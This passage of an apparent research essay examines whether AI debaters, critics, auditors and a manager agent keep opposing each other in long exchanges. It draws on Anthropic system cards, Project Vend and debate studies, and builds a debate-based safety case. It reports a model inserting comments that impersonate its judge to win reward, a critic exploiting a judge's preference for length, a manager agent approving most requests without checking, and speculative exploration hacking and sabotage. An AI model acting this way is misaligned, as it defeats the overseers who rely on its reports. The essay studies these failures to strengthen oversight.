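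Claude Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended with the two copies discussing in circles why they couldn't stop. In one, they wrote a sonnet and then began saying goodbye. One copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it, and the farewells continued. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but lost track of it within a few turns. Anthropic describes a general lack of direction when models have no external objective. These results fit Bowman's account, because the outcome changed between model generations but the idle turns that produced it remained.

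These were free conversations, however, so the disappearance of the spiritual state doesn't show that newer auditors keep to their work. The same system card includes some encouraging observations from software projects, where Claude Mythos Preview stayed on task in long sessions and assigned work to subagents. When one returned incorrect information, the model identified the mistake and fixed its cause. Users sometimes found its instructions to subagents dismissive or "shouty", nearly the opposite of the mutual praise in the earlier conversations.

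A later model seems to have checked its subagents less reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes Claude Mythos 5's review of the alignment section. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. It also recommended that Anthropic acknowledge the automated audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyze such settings.

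The automated audit of Claude Opus 5 was a large red-teaming exercise, with about 3,200 investigations based on roughly 1,600 scenarios. The investigators were Mythos and a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.8, which has no safeguards and is presumably less likely to refuse a harmful role. An investigator could rewind or restart the conversation, so one investigation could contain dozens of separate conversations from the target's point of view. Each conversation is therefore short for the target, but the investigator still has to stay in its role across all of them.

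A judge scored the target's behavior on several dozen dimensions. A good score can come from a well-behaved target or a weak investigator, so the scores can't show whether an investigator was gentler in its twentieth conversation than in its first. Anthropic could check this by having the judge grade the investigator's messages in order.

### A lenient manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the longest-running tests of an agent assigned to restrain another. An AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran a small business in Anthropic's offices, selling snacks and other goods to staff. In the first phase, Claudius gave away items and granted discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and pressure Claudius to perform. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions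 needed the manager's approval and that every price needed a margin of at least 50 percent.

Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items halved, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash kept the voice of a strict executive ("Execute with discipline. Build the empire.") but performed only part of the function.

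The approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash gave in to Claudius. Some requests may have deserved approval, and a manager that was lenient from the start would produce the same rate as one that softened over several months. The fall in discounts is hard to interpret too, because Claudius also received new instructions, better tools and a newer model during the second phase. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

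Cash, the manager, also failed to object when both agents should have been cautious. A staff member proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds, then canceled the plan when another staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash had no objection to begin with, so this was not a case of giving one up under pressure.

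Staff also sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had talked through the night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius promised an "ultimate final response and conclusion". Both agents were apparently trying to end the conversation, but each closing message prompted another. Bowman's account would predict this for two agents with no customers to serve and no way to stop.

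Anthropic eventually solved some of these problems, including the nightly conversations, with what it calls more aggressive prompting. Better prompts also helped Claudius resist unwise discounts, although staff had by then grown tired of asking for them. The shop also moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during this phase, and Sonnet 4.5 is from the first generation of models in which the spiritual state disappeared from the open-ended tests. Anthropic doesn't say which model was running on those nights, so the upgrade may partly explain why the conversations stopped.

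Procedures worked better than supervision by a second agent. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. This was among the most effective changes, and it didn't depend on whether a second agent would refuse.

Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots, which makes sense because both ran on the same model. It suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a second copy with a stricter title would have the same inclination whenever it reviewed a request. Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered merchandise, was a more successful addition, partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's. But Clothius made its own products and didn't have to refuse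 Claudius anything, so its success doesn't show that a clearer job description would have made Cash stricter. A manager built on a different model, with the same prompt and requests, would have been a better test of whether the shared model was the problem.

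## What the loss of a role would do to oversight

When Seymour Cash approved too many requests, the shop's accounts could show the cost. An overseer who relies on a debater, a critic or an auditor often has no such record, because people use them for work they can't grade themselves. The harm from a lost role therefore depends on what the overseer concludes when the model stops opposing.

### A judge who hears one side

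If one debater stops opposing the other, the judge has something close to consultancy, where only one model argues. In the human trials of Khan and colleagues, judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. The researchers read all 161 mistaken cases. In 74 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that suited its case, and the judge could not tell whether it was hiding contrary ones. An opponent who had read the story and was trying to win would quote any such passage.

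*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that argues for the answer it prefers, both alone and against a second copy that had to argue for the other answer. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judges about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When it had an opponent, the judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for two AI judges of claims about Covid and the climate. A lone consultant that was confidently wrong sharply lowered their accuracy, which fell less in debates.

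Consultancy is only a rough stand-in for a debate in which one side gives up. A debater who openly concedes tells the judge that the debate is over, whereas one who keeps its position but stops attacking leaves the judge believing that both sides have had a proper hearing. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem. In 26 percent of the debates that were judged wrongly, or about 3 percent of all debates, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent's arguments.

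A missing opponent does more damage in training, because the model can be rewarded for answers the judge wrongly approves. In a baseline from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Alice wrote solutions without Bob to criticize them, and she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, whereas with Bob it reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level.

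If Bob stopped objecting, Alice might be in much the same position as if she had no critic. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having none, so a critic may have to keep improving as well as keep objecting.

### Silence that passes for approval

A critic's silence can mean that it found nothing or that it withdrew what it found. Suppose that one program in five has a serious flaw, and that a critic objects to 80 percent of the flawed programs and to none of the sound ones. If the critic raises no objection, the chance of a flaw is

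0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80) = 4.8 percent.

Now let the program's author reply, and suppose that the critic withdraws half of its objections, all of them valid. The chance of a flaw in a program with no remaining objection rises to

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80) = 13 percent.

Procedures that stop once the critic agrees, like Qiu and Gill's, should therefore record each objection together with the reason for dropping it.

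Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge may not make up for the critic's lapse. The experiments covered five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and a critic helped in three. In those three, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's verdict. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. A judge that follows a good critic this closely would probably accept its mistaken approvals too.

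In the other two pairings, having a critic made the judge check less. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, and in 16 to 31 percent with one. Adding the critic didn't measurably change its overall accuracy. But if the critic began to approve solutions out of habit, neither model would be checking much.

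### An audit that finds nothing

An audit reports what the auditor managed to provoke. If each turn of real probing has a chance *q* of bringing out some bad behavior, *k* such turns bring it out with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If *q* is 5 percent, thirty turns of probing would find the behavior 79 percent of the time. If the auditor probes for ten turns and then just chats for twenty, the transcript is equally long, but the chance of finding the behavior drops to 40 percent. A developer who counts all thirty turns as probing would estimate a 21 percent chance of having missed the behavior, when the actual chance is 60 percent.

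When an auditor loses its role, only the results that show no misbehavior become less trustworthy. If the target misbehaves at turn 8, that finding is still valid whatever the auditor does afterwards. But in the Anthropic evaluations that drifted into spiritual talk, a developer would learn very little from a good score on the later turns.

The error could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a developer audits each new release with its newest auditor, and the newest auditor stops testing early. The share of audits that find the behavior would fall from 79 to 40 percent, and the new release would look about twice as safe even if it behaved the same as the old one. The developer could detect this by reporting the number of turns in which the auditor was still testing, or by running the old auditor on the new release.

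### What the debate-based safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The main danger is sabotage, for example through false results.

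The case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well is honest most of the time.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

Claim 1 depends most directly on opposition. Playing well means being close to an equilibrium, which rules out debaters that leave winning objections unused. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might leave them unused deliberately through *exploration hacking*, avoiding successful strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. It might hold back counterarguments to hide them from people. An agreeable debater would hold back the same counterarguments without any plan. Agreeableness is probably the easier problem, because the debater isn't trying to resist the reward.

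One proposed test is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. It is meant to check Alice, but a large fall would also show that Bob had been leaving good objections unused.

Claim 2 depends on the debaters opposing each other within each debate. A complete debate would follow every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge would decide each line. Because this would take far too long, the debaters follow a single line, and its outcome is evidence of who would have won the complete debate. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. The inference fails if one side stops trying. If Alice's argument contains a false step and Bob challenges a true one instead, the judge sees only the true step and rules for Alice.

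For claim 3, the company keeps training the agent during use. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and the verdicts supply the rewards for regular retraining. This should correct any drift toward dishonesty, but only while the debaters still oppose each other. If the debaters have become too agreeable, the verdicts that should correct the drift come from debates with too little opposition.

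Claim 4 relies partly on a check of the finished paper. A version of the model debates the paper *n* times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. This repetition protects against a critic that fails by chance, but not against a weakness that all its copies share. Suppose a false paper passes one debate 20 percent of the time. If the debates are independent, it passes five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But suppose that for one false paper in twenty, no copy of the model will press an objection, perhaps because every copy finds the conclusion plausible. Then at least 5 percent of false papers pass, however many debates the company runs.

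Other parts of the case would be uncertain even with debaters that never abandoned their roles. The datacentre must be secure, and the human judgments behind the rewards must be free of large systematic errors, because training averages out only random ones. Buhl and colleagues also had in mind the prover–estimator protocol, in which Bob has no answer to defend. Their case therefore needs the debaters' rewards to conflict, but not necessarily their positions. They judge that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

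### When the wrong side gives in

Someone might reply that concessions help the judge. Debaters assigned the wrong answer concede more often, since the model would usually give the right answer if it had no assigned side, so a judge could pick the debater that doesn't concede.

Suppose that when the model believes the right answer, the wrong side concedes in 30 percent of debates and the right side in 5 percent, independently of each other, and that these rates swap when the model believes the wrong answer. The rates are invented, but they show how the reply works and where it fails.

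| Outcome | Model believes the right answer | Model believes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong side concedes | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Only the right side concedes | 3.5% | 28.5% |
| Both concede | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Neither concedes | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Exactly one side keeps its assigned role in 32 percent of debates. A judge who follows that side is right in 89 percent of these cases (28.5 / 32) if the model's own answer is right, but in only 11 percent if it is wrong.

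Models are right more often than not, so the first column should apply more often. If the model believes the right answer on a share *b* of the questions, the judge who follows lone holdouts is right with probability

0.89*b* + 0.11(1 − *b*).

In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the debating model preferred the right answer on 84 percent of the text questions that came without a source article. With *b* at 84 percent, the formula gives 77 percent, so the judge would do better to ask the model for its answer and skip the debate. The same holds for any *b* above one half, because these concessions only pass on the model's belief with added noise.

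The average also doesn't show which questions concessions harm. If the judge is right 70 percent of the time when neither side concedes, and guesses when both do, concessions raise its accuracy to 76 percent on questions where the model's belief is right and lower it to 51 percent where the belief is wrong. With *b* at 84 percent, overall accuracy is 72 percent, slightly above the 70 percent it would be without concessions. A developer might take this for an improvement, although the judge is now barely better than chance on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the reason for having a judge.

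The reply is stronger if debaters concede because their opponents have refuted them. Irving and colleagues expected debates to end that way, and such a concession can correct a belief the model started with. To test whether refutation explains the concessions, researchers could take questions that the model answers wrongly when asked alone, and count which side concedes. If the wrong side still concedes more often, the debate has contributed something beyond the model's initial belief. Until someone runs this test, a judge should give weight to the reasons in a concession and very little to the fact that a debater conceded.

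### Whether oversight needs long exchanges

Role loss over many turns would matter less if short exchanges gave judges the full benefit of debate, and early evidence suggests that they often do. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo held steady. The researchers used three rounds in their main experiments so that a debater could criticize its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, though they thought training might teach debaters to use the extra rounds better.

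Further rounds might still be useful if the debaters kept doing their jobs, and neither result rules this out. When Khan and colleagues examined the mistaken debates, they often found debaters repeating quotations from earlier rounds instead of presenting new evidence.

Newer results mostly agree with the old ones. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses debate to help a model judge the safety of other models' replies. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. The paper attributes the decline to accumulating noise and errors, but a drop of 0.01 could easily be chance.

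Peer debates level off as well. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that accuracy and agreement among three agents rose until about the fourth round and then barely changed. In *RedDebate* (2025), where agents discuss how to answer harmful prompts safely, going from one round to five reduced errors only modestly. Once these agents agree, they have little left to discuss, but debaters with fixed sides need not reach that point.

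The clearest exception comes from the 2026 training experiments, in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique made the verdicts more reliable and her own solutions more accurate. Her accuracy came close to what she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had no advantage. An extra turn may therefore help most when the judge can't check the work alone, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. However, the rebuttal was only the third turn, so this result isn't evidence about turns much later in a debate.

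Designers may also get some of the benefit of opposition without a long exchange. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to win debates and others to persuade as lone consultants, then showed judges one speech for each answer. The two formats look identical to a judge when each side gives only one speech, because neither side replies to the other. Yet from halfway through training, judges were more accurate with speeches from the debate-trained models. Training against an opponent seems to have made the speeches more informative.

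Other designs need long exchanges. A Petri auditor needs time to build a scenario and try several approaches. The debates in the safety case break an argument into levels of smaller claims, and each level makes the debate longer. Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments so far have used simple protocols with few levels.

### Judges who err although the sides stay opposed

Two studies from October 2026 tested judges on debates whose sides had fixed, opposing positions. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. The wording rule described earlier was meant to keep the debaters from converging. Each human judge picked one of two statements, read a debate of three speeches per side, and picked again.

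Among the 92 people who judged debates, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent (38 people) to 57.6 percent (53 people). Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This supports debate, but the debate group started below chance and had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be luck with groups of this size.

The same debates affected AI judges very differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a change that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The debaters were equally opposed for every judge, so the difference must come from the judges.

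Some AI judges were instructed to hold a false general belief, as in the panels described earlier. When Sonnet 4 judged alone with such a belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after a debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent after a consultancy, possibly because a debate always includes a speaker who agrees with the judge's mistake, while a consultant with the right answer does not. With the same kind of belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after a debate, but it was still wrong about four times in five.

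In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They repeated an early piece of information to anchor the judge, padded the case, used fallacies or added technical jargon. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

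The manipulation moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. All four techniques moved verdicts in that direction, though none had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only about 30 percent of the judges could identify which side had used the manipulation, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

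The 8.6 points may overstate the effect in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent answered the original arguments and could not point out any new fallacy. A live opponent might have undone some of the manipulation. In the terms used earlier, both debaters kept their positions, but one could not fully perform its function.

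Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so this result compares two stories with two different ones, and the second pair may have been harder to solve.

Good judgments require more than lasting roles. The judge must be able to use what the debaters say, and the debaters must win by giving reasons that bear on the answer. Training can undermine the second condition even when the debaters keep their roles. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. They expect debate training to end in this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. Bob still fully opposed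 Alice, so a test that measured only his opposition would have missed the problem.
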